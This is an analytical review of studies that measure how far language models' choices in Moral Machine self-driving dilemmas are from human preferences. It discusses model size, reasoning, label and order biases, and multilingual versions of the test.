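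For scale, a model that flipped a coin for every dilemma would be at a distance of 1.1 to 1.2 from the rounded human values above, and a model that always took the majority's side would be at 2.1 to 2.2. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus were therefore about as far from human preferences as random choice would be, and GPT-4o was only slightly closer. The small Gemma 2 models, at about 2.0, were much further away than random choice, which is only possible for a model with strong preferences.

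Splitting the squared distance into its parts, as with the invented models earlier, shows how different these families are. The table includes only the preferences that have a number in the article's text, and the human value for gender is taken as 0.1.

| | Excess in the human direction | Wrong direction | Shortfall | Distance these imply | Reported distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
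| GPT-4 | 0.42 to 0.52 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 | about 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Exaggeration accounts for more than four fifths of the total for GPT-4. For the two Claude models, about 70% comes from preferences in the opposite direction from people's, though their preferences for humans and for women were also too strong. The implied distances for GPT-4 and Claude are close to the reported ones, so the missing preferences cannot matter much for those models. The implied distance for GPT-4o is too low, probably because its value for pedestrians is only a lower bound. These are rough sums from rounded figures, but rounding cannot explain such a large difference between the model families.

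The model family closest to people in this study is also among the clearest examples of exaggeration. GPT-4 came closest because its preferences rarely ran in the opposite direction from people's.

### Size and updates among the 52 models

Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54 (*p* = 0.0076), where −1 would mean that every larger model was closer than every smaller one. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of those with 1 to 8 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.6.

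Commercial models had a median distance of 0.9, against 1.2 for open models, but open models above 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Something that comes with size therefore explains more of the distance than whether a model is commercial or open. There are large exceptions, though. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, about the same as models nine times its size, while Llama 3.1 with the same number of parameters had a distance of 1.6. Llama 3.2 had a smaller distance with 1 billion parameters than with 3 billion.

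Newer versions were not reliably closer to human preferences. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma's distance from them rose from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over two updates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.9 to 1.1. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, then rose to 1.0 with an update in October 2024. Claude Haiku's distance increased between versions 3 and 3.5. GPT-4 was closer to human preferences than the GPT-4o models that succeeded it.

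A model's distance from human preferences can stay stable while its own preferences change a good deal. All the GPT-3.5 versions had distances between 0.7 and 0.9, even though their preference for the law-abiding went from twice the human value to zero. The human value is 0.3 or 0.4, so an exaggerated preference of 0.7 and no preference at all are about equally far from it.

### Seventy-five configurations and a scaling law

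In January 2026, Takemoto studied the effect of model size again, using 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They include versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, and 95% of them came out in 2024 or 2025. Some models appear in two configurations, one that answers directly and one that uses extended reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Configurations with extended reasoning answered 5,000 scenarios, and the others answered 10,000.

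Larger models were again closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Takemoto describes the trend as a power law,

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10),

where *D* is the distance from human preferences and *S* is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the distance by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, which is a reduction of about 21%. Three such steps, a thousandfold increase in size, multiply it by 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about one half.

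The fit is only moderate, with size accounting for half of the variation in distance (*R*² = 0.50, on logarithmic scales). After Takemoto allowed for model family, the typical model still missed the fitted line by around 20%, about the same as the change in distance associated with a tenfold difference in size. A plain logarithmic curve did almost as well (*R*² = 0.47), so the evidence for a slow decline is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Some of the sizes are also uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts and Takemoto used estimates from other researchers.

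The scatter also seems to narrow as models grow, with large models staying closer to the line than small ones. Takemoto judged this from the chart, without a statistical test. He suggests that large models may be converging on a shared moral profile that reflects their training data, or that each may be answering more consistently.

Release date had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for size (*p* = 0.76). This is consistent with the results for the 52 earlier models, where updates had erratic effects. The release-date result is weak evidence about progress in general, because almost all of the models came out within two years of each other.

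Extended reasoning lowered the distance *D*, mainly in small models. Takemoto's final regression puts its effect on log₁₀ *D* at −0.156 + 0.057 × log₁₀ *S*, where *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Reasoning therefore lowers the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and the effect vanishes at around 550 billion. That last figure is uncertain because the 0.057 coefficient has a standard error nearly half its size. The pattern would make sense if small models often misread a scenario and reasoning helps them keep track of who is where, while larger models already read it correctly and have less to gain.

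### Do larger models exaggerate less?

Takemoto reads the fall in distance as increasingly human-like judgment, but it could come from less exaggeration or from fewer errors of direction.

Takemoto's regression with size alone predicts a distance from human preferences of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1 trillion. Choosing by coin flip gives a distance of 1.1 to 1.2. On average, then, a model needs roughly 10 billion parameters before its choices are closer to people's than random ones are. Below that size, a good part of the trend is models improving from worse than chance to chance level.

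A model can do worse than chance just by exaggerating every preference, as the model that always sides with the majority does. But several of the small models in the 2025 study saved the smaller group or the pets, so much of their large distance from human preferences came from favouring the side that most people did not. The improvement with size among the smaller models therefore probably reflects mostly fewer errors of this kind.

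Some of the largest models of 2023 and 2024 came close to people's preference for sparing humans over pets, while others exaggerated it. The human AMCE is 0.6, and the largest Llama models landed near that value. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had an AMCE of 0.9, which is 0.3 too high. They were still much closer to people than the small model Llama 3.2, which had an AMCE of −0.1 and so did not show the preference.

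The 2026 paper analyses only the total distance, so it doesn't show which kind of error shrinks as models get larger. A fairly simple calculation could show this, because Takemoto has released the nine preference values for every configuration. One could sort each squared gap by whether the model's preference is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, then plot the three totals against model size. If wrong-direction errors account for nearly all of the decline, the scaling law describes models getting better at understanding a dilemma and siding with the majority. It would then give no reason to expect that even larger models will reproduce the share of people who disagree with the majority.

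Takemoto also suggests that models would have to be scaled up much further to reach human-level performance. The distance from the human average can't support that claim, because a distance of zero means matching the average of millions of people, which hardly any individual would do. Someone who always spares the humans and always spares the larger group has AMCEs of 1 on those two preferences, which is further from the average than GPT-4 is. None of the three studies reports how far a typical person is from the human average, which would be the natural standard for a single model.

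### Adding randomness

If a model is too decisive, making it less certain should bring its choices closer to people's. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) tested this on Moral Machine dilemmas by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network, while the models were answering. The models became more uncertain, and their choices moved significantly closer to human ones.

We should expect some of this improvement from arithmetic alone. If a model ignores the dilemma and flips a coin in 40% of cases, all its AMCEs shrink to 60% of their former size. If GPT-4 did this, its distance from people would fall from between 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.45, which is closer than any of the 52 models came. This estimate uses GPT-4's rounded values and assumes that it matches people on the preferences for which the table gives no number. Its moral views would not have improved, and they would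 have no effect on its answers in 40% of dilemmas. Coin flips would also weaken Claude 3 Opus's preference for the less fit, but it would still be the reverse of people's.

The dropout result is therefore good evidence that overconfidence contributed to the distance in the models tested, though it is not evidence that the added uncertainty fell on the dilemmas that divide people most.

### Evidence from newer models

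None of the three replications includes the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Two works from 2026 are relevant to newer models, but neither gives preference values that can be compared with the human ones.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies models that could either act on their own answer or pass the decision on. It includes Moral Machine dilemmas to check whether the results held outside ordinary tasks. Six models, including Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, escalated these dilemmas between 68% and 100% of the time. The rate was lowest for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, at around 70%, and above 90% for the 397-billion-parameter version. The researchers interpret the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

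A trained habit of deferring to people would produce the same result. Either way, a model that spares the humans 95% of the time when it must pick a case, as in Takemoto's studies, might prefer not to pick one at all. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants also chose equal treatment when that option was available.

The other work concerns how decisive newer models are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, all released in 2025. Each dilemma paired two short descriptions of wrongdoing, unrelated to cars, that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The model had to say which was worse. The seven principles gave 21 possible pairs. The researchers repeated the test at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders,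 which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option as the first word of its reply, rather than sampling answers.

They then checked whether a single ranking of the principles could account for each set. Under a lenient standard, the model had to give the answer implied by the ranking at least a 50% probability for every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. Under a strict standard of 90%, only eight passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the lenient test in nine of its 12 sets and the strict one in none.

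If every current model made near-certain choices between moral considerations, more sets should have passed the strict test. GPT-5.2 often made such choices, and the others rarely did. However, one close call among 21 pairs is enough to fail the test, so a model could fail while being very decisive on the other 20. The researchers also ran the models without extended reasoning. They did not compare the strength of the models' choices with people's, so a model could miss the 90% mark and still be more one-sided than people.

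Wasson and colleagues' most useful finding for the Moral Machine studies is that averaging can hide inconsistency in a model's answers. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent and very similar moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For most of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Reversing the order of the two descriptions often changed the result. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

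An AMCE is also an average over thousands of scenarios. Suppose a model strongly favours whichever age group appears in Case 1. Its choices for the young and the elderly cancel out, and its AMCE for age is close to zero. The model would seem to have a mild or divided view on age, although every choice was firm and depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o's value of 0.2 for age could hide such an order effect, but a value above 0.9 cannot, because it means that fewer than one choice in 20 went the other way.

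## Whether answer labels and unbalanced scenarios produced the results

A language model may answer "Case 1" because of who dies in it, because it tends to choose that label (label bias), or because it tends to choose an option for its place in the prompt (order bias). In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg argue that these biases, combined with a fault in Takemoto's scenarios, have led researchers to overinterpret models' answers as moral preferences. The objection is strong for small models and some of the weaker preferences, but it does not explain GPT-4's strong preferences for humans and larger groups.

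### Changing the labels

Oh and Demberg first repeated Takemoto's test of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model (2023), with the same settings and 50,000 scenarios. The preferences came out virtually identical. They then gave the model the same scenarios in three altered forms:

- The two texts kept their order but exchanged labels, so that "Case 2" came first.
- The labels stayed where they were and the two texts changed places.
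- The labels "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2".

Changing the answer labels to letters reversed nearly all of Llama 2's preferences. With letters, it almost always chose "(B)" or declined to answer. With numbered cases, it strongly preferred "Case 1" when that label came second. A model that responded only to the content would spare the same groups regardless of the labels or their order.

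A model that always answers "(B)" ignores who dies, so its AMCEs should be close to zero, but Llama 2's were strongly significant. Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the scenarios and found that it distributed the characters unevenly between the two answer labels.

### A model that always answers "Case 1"

Suppose a model answers "Case 1" to every dilemma. If "Case 1" spares the humans in half of the dilemmas about humans and pets, the model spares each group half the time and its AMCE is 0. If "Case 1" spares the humans in 60% of them, the model spares humans 60% of the time and pets 40%. Its AMCE is then 0.2, so it appears to prefer humans even though its answer doesn't depend on who is spared.

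More generally, let *f* be the share of dilemmas in which "Case 1" spares a given group, and let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are "Case 1". If the model ignores the content,

AMCE = (2*c* − 1)(2*f* − 1).

In Takemoto's scenarios, the imbalance was about 75 to 25 for all six character attributes. The table applies the formula to Oh and Demberg's counts, assuming either a model that always answers "Case 1" or one that does so 36% of the time. GPT-4 chose "Case 1" in 36% of its valid answers in a later run. The last column gives the AMCEs that bin Ahmad and Takemoto reported for GPT-4, with a dash where they gave no number in the text.

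| Preference for sparing | "Case 1" spares them in | AMCE, always "Case 1" | AMCE, "Case 1" 36% of the time | GPT-4, reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| larger groups | 75% | 0.50 | −0.14 | above 0.9 |
| humans over pets | 25% | −0.51 | 0.15 | above 0.9 |
| the young | 24% | −0.51 | 0.15 | – |
| people of high status | 75% | 0.50 | −0.14 | – |
| the fit | 74% | 0.49 | −0.14 | −0.1 |
| women | 25% | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
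| the law-abiding | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| pedestrians over passengers | all or none | 1 or −1 | 0.29 or −0.29 | 0.5 |

The last row is the worst case because the program always put passengers under the same label when a scenario set them against pedestrians. It also always put swerving under one label and staying on course under the other. For these two attributes, nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a model preferred an option or tended to choose its label.

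The imbalance explains why "(B)" reversed Llama 2's preferences, since always choosing the second option flips every sign in the third column. It explains less of the original result, because Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in only 53% of its valid answers. A bias that small produces AMCEs of only about 0.03, unless it was much stronger for some attributes than for others.

### How much of GPT-4's exaggeration could be an artefact

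A model that chooses only by the label gets at most 0.51 for humans over pets in these scenarios, so label bias alone cannot produce a value above 0.9. A bias toward one label also cannot inflate both of GPT-4's strongest preferences, because favouring "Case 1" raises the value for larger groups but lowers the value for humans.

The reported values give a minimum for what GPT-4 would have scored if the scenarios had been balanced. It spared the pets in fewer than 5% of dilemmas. Its balanced score would be lowest if all of these fell in the quarter of dilemmas where "Case 1" spared the humans. GPT-4 would then have spared the pets in at most about 20% of that quarter and never in the rest. If the two arrangements had been equally common, it would have spared the pets in about 10% of dilemmas, for an AMCE of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for people. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.8 for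 the preference for larger groups. The imbalance did not affect the preference for the law-abiding, 0.6 in GPT-4 and 0.8 in GPT-4o, because those scenarios were balanced.

GPT-4's other two exaggerated preferences are less certain. A label bias like the one in the table would account for about 0.14 of its 0.4 preference for women, and could account for 0.29 of its 0.5 preference for pedestrians. In the sample dilemma that Oh and Demberg print, "Case 2" spares the pedestrians, so a bias towards "Case 2" would have inflated that preference if the program always gave that label to the option sparing pedestrians. The labels could also account for all of GPT-4's slight preference for the less fit, which makes it weaker evidence that the model favours protecting the vulnerable. However, three Claude 3 and 3.5 models scored −0.5 on fitness, a preference too strong for such a mild bias to explain.

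### Balanced scenarios, model by model

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each group was equally likely to appear under either label, and ran eight models from 2023 and 2024. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and most of their AMCEs were close to zero. Oh and Demberg's counts do not support their report that both versions had a marked preference for passengers. The first version chose "Case 1" in only 237 of the roughly 25,000 dilemmas about passengers and pedestrians. It saved the passengers in all 237, but that gives an AMCE of about 0.02 if the labels were balanced.

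GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed preferences on several attributes. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 used the two labels almost equally, while GPT-4 answered "Case 2" nearly twice as often as "Case 1". Oh and Demberg say these preferences differ substantially from those Takemoto reported on many attributes, and they could not tell whether the models had any preference about fitness or swerving. They plot the balanced AMCEs without listing them, so the size of each change is hard to judge. The floor of 0.8 is the more useful figure for GPT-4's preferences for humans and larger groups.

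Balancing the scenarios prevents a model's bias toward an answer label from creating false preferences, but the bias still makes real preferences, and any exaggeration of them, look weaker than they are. If a model follows the label in a share *b* of dilemmas and otherwise has a preference of strength *t*, its AMCE is (1 − *b*)*t*. A model that always spares the humans when it attends to the content, but follows the label in 40% of dilemmas, scores 0.6, exactly the human value.

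The same effect may have slightly influenced the human figures. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* explains that the Moral Machine website randomised which outcome appeared on the left. Visitors who habitually clicked one side would therefore have pulled the human AMCEs towards zero.

### Sixteen forms of the same dilemma

Oh and Demberg then tested four open models on the balanced scenarios in 16 forms, combining both sets of labels with eight versions of the prompt. These versions included the swaps above, different separators between the prompt's parts, and a question about which case is better "for you". They did not run this test on the GPT models. As a control, they also ran the 16 forms on scenarios without a dilemma, in which one option killed people and the other spared them.

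| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice changed when labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Choice changed when texts swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Same choice in all 16 forms | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Control: correct with "Case 1/2" | 90% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Control: correct with "(A)/(B)" | 51% | 81% | 91% | 94% |

Mistral mostly kept its choice when the labels moved and changed it when the texts moved, as a model would if it kept picking the same position. Oh and Demberg interpret these results as a preference for a particular label, but a model with that preference would change its choice in both of the first two rows.

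The third row appears to show serious inconsistency, but some of it could come from random sampling. The temperature was 0.6, and Oh and Demberg do not report how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. A model that drew each answer at random to match an 80 to 20 human split on every dilemma would give different answers to any two forms 32% of the time, and the same answer to all 16 forms in under 3% of dilemmas. This measure would therefore rate the model as seriously lacking in robustness, even though it matched the human distribution perfectly.

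*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) later found that surface edits to everyday dilemmas changed 7.5% of verdicts, compared with a baseline of 4% to 13% when models answered the same question again.

The results for single attributes are more informative. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas in which only that attribute differed, and compared the answers to three versions of each dilemma: the original, an altered version, and the altered version with letter labels. When the alteration was to swap the texts of the two options, Llama 3.1 70B's three answers differed in 4% of the dilemmas about humans and pets and 16% of those about group size. For age, fitness and gender, they differed in 73% to 78% of the dilemmas, about the 75% that coin flips would give.

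The largest of the four models still preferred humans when the texts and labels changed, except when "Case 2" came before "Case 1". In that format, it answered 54% of the dilemmas about humans and pets inconsistently. Oh and Demberg suspect that the model had rarely encountered such a format. This is plausible, because its accuracy in the control fell from 98% to 79% when "(B)" came before "(A)".

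Llama 3.1's choice between humans and pets barely varied when nothing else was at stake. Its three answers disagreed in 4% of these dilemmas, whereas an 80 to 20 split would have produced disagreement in 48%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models seemed to match people, with AMCEs of 0.5 to 0.6 for humans over pets, but Llama 3.1's moderate AMCE probably comes from scenarios in which another attribute outweighed species.

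Oh and Demberg conclude from the dilemmas and controls that large models understand the task but cannot weigh moral values reliably. A milder explanation fits the differences between attributes at least as well. A model with no firm preference on gender still has to choose an option, so the option's label or position determines its choice.

### Order and label effects in newer models

Research on newer models supports this explanation. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Reversing the form of the question made little difference when a model clearly favoured one side, but the answers split widely when the model was nearly indifferent. Every configuration showed at least one bias of this kind, and a model that favoured the first option with one pair of labels could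 favour the last with another. Swapping the order of the options under a single pair of labels is therefore not enough to control for these biases.

The order effects that Wasson and colleagues found were also common. The ranking of principles, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with no change in three of its six comparisons. But on simpler trolley dilemmas, Jin and colleagues report that most of the models they tested were almost perfectly consistent when the options were swapped.

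Balancing the labels can also make a model that habitually picks one letter look moderate. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested nine models on 18 value dilemmas, with each option under each letter half of the time. The paper scored how one-sided the choices were from 0 to 1, the same scale as an AMCE without its sign. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 through a subscription command-line tool, but on 11 of the 18 dilemmas it mostly chose the same letter whichever way the options were ordered. On the other seven it scored 0.62. Its overall score through Anthropic's API was 0.66. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 0.06 to 0.63 when a different set-up let it reason before answering.

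A researcher who saw only the 0.34 might conclude that Opus 4.8 was undecided in the way a divided public is. Won and colleagues argue that a low score means little until the researcher has ruled out that the model kept choosing the same answer letter regardless of what it stood for. They do not treat the higher scores as the models' true values either.

### What would settle it

Takemoto has not answered the objection in detail. The 52-model study came out a month after Oh and Demberg's paper and does not discuss label or order bias. In his 2026 study of 75 configurations, Takemoto cites their paper in one sentence, granting that other prompts might give different numbers but saying he expects "directional trends to remain consistent". That leaves open whether the preferences would be as strong.

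Takemoto has published the models' responses, so part of the question can be answered without new data. Anyone could calculate how often a model spared the humans when "Case 1" spared them and how often when "Case 2" did, then average the two rates. The same method would correct the imbalance for all six character attributes, but not for passengers versus pedestrians or for swerving, because the opposite arrangement never occurred for those.

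The rest needs a new run that gives each model the same dilemmas in both orders, with several pairs of labels and several paraphrases, and repeats some prompts to measure ordinary variation. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes a similar set of tests for trolley problems. One variant describes the situation without naming the "Trolley Problem", in case the name triggers a trained response.

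The researcher should report an AMCE for each form, along with the share of dilemmas in which the model kept to one letter or position. The researcher should also have the model answer some of the dilemmas in its own words. Huang tried this and had two other models classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies. If a model's AMCE for humans over pets stays well above 0.6 in every form, neither the labels nor the imbalance can be the cause of that preference.

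## The same dilemmas in more than 100 languages

The replications so far used English prompts, so they cannot show whether a model's preferences are equally strong in other languages. Jin and colleagues tested this with MultiTP (Multilingual Trolley Problems), a set of short dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate for a total of 107 languages including English, and presented each with its two groups in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts. In a typical dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill either a boy or an elderly man, and the model says which one the car should save. The dilemmas leave out traffic signals, passengers and swerving, which leaves six attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and status.

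The 19 models date from 2022 to 2024 and include GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini, and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi.

### The misalignment score

For each of six attributes, Jin and colleagues record the share of a model's choices that spared the humans, the larger group, the young, the women, the fit or the people of high status. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between these six shares and the corresponding shares for human respondents, which ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A model that differs from the human respondents by about 25 percentage points on every attribute scores 0.6 (0.245 × √6). Jin and colleagues calculate the score for each language, then average the scores, giving more weight to languages with more speakers.

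Only three models scored below 0.6, and all three were versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. The table also includes two reference points, calculated from the rounded worldwide human values given earlier.

| | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 (2022) | 0.64 |
| Always the majority's side | about 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2 72B (2024) | 1.20 |
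| GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) | 1.45 |

The best of the 19 models was therefore about as far from people's preferences as coin flips would be. However, its shares for each attribute show that it was not choosing at random.

### Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini

GPT-4o Mini's choices were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over animals in 100% of cases. Jin and colleagues attribute most of its high score to these extreme choices. Llama 3.1 70B's choices were more moderate. The table gives its average shares and those of two older Llama models of the same size.

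| Share sparing | People (rounded) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| humans | 80% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| larger groups | 75% to 85% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| the young | 75% | 76% | 77% | 69% |
| people of high status | 65% | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| the fit | 60% | 70% | 69% | 77% |
| women | 55% | 85% | 91% | 84% |

All three exaggerate the preference for women far more than the preference for humans. Across the 19 models, gender also had the strongest correlation with the overall score (0.87), followed by age (0.69) and fitness (0.68), while the other three correlations were 0.45 or lower. People's preferences on gender and fitness are weak, so models can overshoot them by the most.

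Exaggeration cannot fully explain GPT-4o Mini's score of 1.45, however. If a model takes the same side as most people on an attribute, its share and the human share both lie between 50% and 100%, so the gap is at most 0.5. Six gaps of 0.5 give a score of √1.5, or about 1.22. GPT-4o Mini must therefore have favoured the less popular side on some attributes in at least some languages. Its answers also varied about as much between languages as Llama 3.1 70B's did, whereas a model that always took the majority's side would not vary at all. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because they change which answers count, and models avoided questions about gender more than questions about species or numbers.

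### One fixed answer per dilemma

Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each model gives one fixed answer to each combination of dilemma, order and language. Llama 3.1 70B spared humans in 87% of these combinations, but the study doesn't directly measure how divided a model is on a single dilemma.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the split between humans and pets seems to come almost entirely from differences between languages. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by how similar the model's six shares were. They report that the model always favoured humans in three of the groups, which contain English, Spanish, Chinese and about 80 other languages. The fourth group has 24 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Georgian, Tamil and Dutch. All of the 13% of choices that spared pets would therefore have come from these 24. If every language counts equally, the model must have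 spared pets more than half the time in this group.

The model that appeared to reproduce human disagreement about pets always chose humans over pets in most languages. In the rest, it chose each about equally often or slightly favoured pets. In English, it exaggerated the preference for humans as much as GPT-4o Mini did. This fits Oh and Demberg's finding that the same model almost never changed its choice between humans and pets when nothing else differed.

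Averaging can also hide variation between languages. Based on the averages in the table above, Llama 3.1 70B is only about 0.3 from people, mostly because of gender, yet its reported score is 0.55. Errors in opposite directions cancel when the shares are averaged across languages first, but not when the distance is calculated separately for each language. Much of the reported score therefore probably comes from inconsistency between languages.

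The order of the two groups had little effect, since Llama 3.1 70B kept its choice in 95% of cases when they were swapped. Wording mattered more. Jin and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B five paraphrases of the opening sentence in 14 languages. At least four of the five led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases, and any two led to the same choice 81% of the time. The models ran at temperature zero, so the different choices in the other 19% came from the change in wording rather than from sampling.

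### Do widely spoken languages do better?

Most models' preferences varied considerably across languages, with standard deviations between 14.7 and 24.7 on a percentage scale. But there was no sign that models' preferences were closer to people's in widely spoken languages. For every model, the correlation between a language's misalignment score and its number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had misalignment scores of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, but 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

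Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality", the idea that models serve speakers of smaller languages worse. The evidence is weak because a model that barely understands a language will answer more or less at random, and random answers score well on this measure. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text in a language a model has seen. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models generally made better moral judgments in English than in other languages, even when the study compared their answers with judgments that people had originally made in those languages.

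Translation quality may also explain some of the variation. Jin and colleagues had people rate the translations in 44 of the languages, and 39 averaged at least 3 out of 5, but many languages had only one rater. Amharic, one of the languages in which Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare pets more often, had the lowest rating, at 2. A weaker preference in a language with a poor translation may just mean that the text was harder to follow.

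### Weak and reversed preferences in ten languages

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, got very different results from some of the same models. They used the Moral Machine's own program to generate 6,500 scenarios with all nine attributes, used its translations into ten languages, and set the temperature to zero. Seven of the 12 models they tried gave enough usable answers to analyse.

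They measured strength as the average size of a model's nine AMCEs, ignoring their signs. They also measured the typical gap between the model's AMCEs and the human ones, using the root mean squared error (for nine AMCEs, the Euclidean distance divided by 3). The Western languages here are English, French, German, Portuguese and Russian, and the Eastern ones are Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

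| | Strength, Western | Strength, Eastern | Strength, Spanish | Strength, all | Gap from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.08 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

No model had stronger preferences than people on average. Three small models, two versions of MPT and one of Falcon, had no measurable preferences. Both people and the models in the table had weaker preferences in the Eastern languages than in the Western ones, but the difference was much larger for the models. This larger difference could reflect regional differences in the training text or the models' weaker ability in the Eastern languages.

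Llama 3 70B's preferences were about as strong as people's, but several were the opposite of theirs. It favoured pets over humans, smaller groups over larger ones, people of low status over those of high status, and passengers over pedestrians. In MultiTP, however, the same model spared humans 94% of the time, and its preferences were the second closest to people's among the 19 models.

The wording of the prompt could well explain the reversal. The system prompt cast the model as a self-driving car that "must choose one of the two scenarios". Each scenario described who would die, so choosing a scenario meant choosing the victims. If a model instead answered as though it were choosing whom to save, all its preferences would be recorded backwards. MultiTP avoids this with a direct question about whom the car should save.

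The size of the gap fits this explanation. The three models without preferences were 0.32 to 0.34 away from people, which is how far the human preferences are from zero. A model with exactly reversed human preferences would be twice as far away, at 0.64 to 0.67, and Llama 3 70B was at 0.67. Llama had little preference on age, so its preferences were not exactly reversed, and some of those that were reversed must have been stronger than people's. A control without a dilemma, like Oh and Demberg's, would show whether the model had misread the question.

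Takemoto's version of GPT-3.5 favoured larger groups, while the version Vida and colleagues tested favoured smaller ones. Vida and colleagues suggest a different reason for this disagreement. They suspect that asking which case was better for autonomous driving, as Takemoto did, pushed the model towards the respectable answer. They did not test other wordings, so neither explanation has direct support.

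The answer format could account for some of the weak preferences. In the ten-language study, models replied with only "1" or "2" and answered 13 dilemmas in one conversation, with their earlier replies still in context. If a model tended to repeat one number, every AMCE would move towards zero, because the order of the scenarios was random. MultiTP listed the two groups without numbers. Llama 3 8B had a strength of only 0.06 in the ten-language study, but in MultiTP it spared humans 88% of the time and women 84%.

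The scores also use different units. Halving Llama 3 70B's gap of 0.67 gives a difference in shares of 0.34, while its MultiTP score of 0.56 corresponds to 0.23 per attribute. The disagreement is still large after conversion, but smaller than in the raw scores. MultiTP is the better guide to which side these models favour because its question is harder to misread.

### Later tests

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, ran MultiTP dilemmas on seven open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in the languages of 20 countries. They used the probability that the model gave to each option rather than one fixed answer, so a 70% probability of sparing the humans counts as 0.7 rather than 1. This removes the main weakness of the temperature-zero scores. Distances ranged from 0.40 for Magistral Small to 0.85 for Llama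 3.3 70B, the successor to the model that came closest in the original study.

Dao-Sy and colleagues then tried to bring the models' answers closer to each country's by combining answers from four personas built from survey data on its values. The distance fell by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models, but little of the improvement seems to depend on using the right country's data. When they gave two Qwen2.5 models the profile of a random or very different country instead, the distance rose by at most 0.003 for the smaller model and about 0.02 for the larger. They also point out that making choices less extreme lowers the distance on its own, and that a well-chosen temperature could have produced part of the gain.

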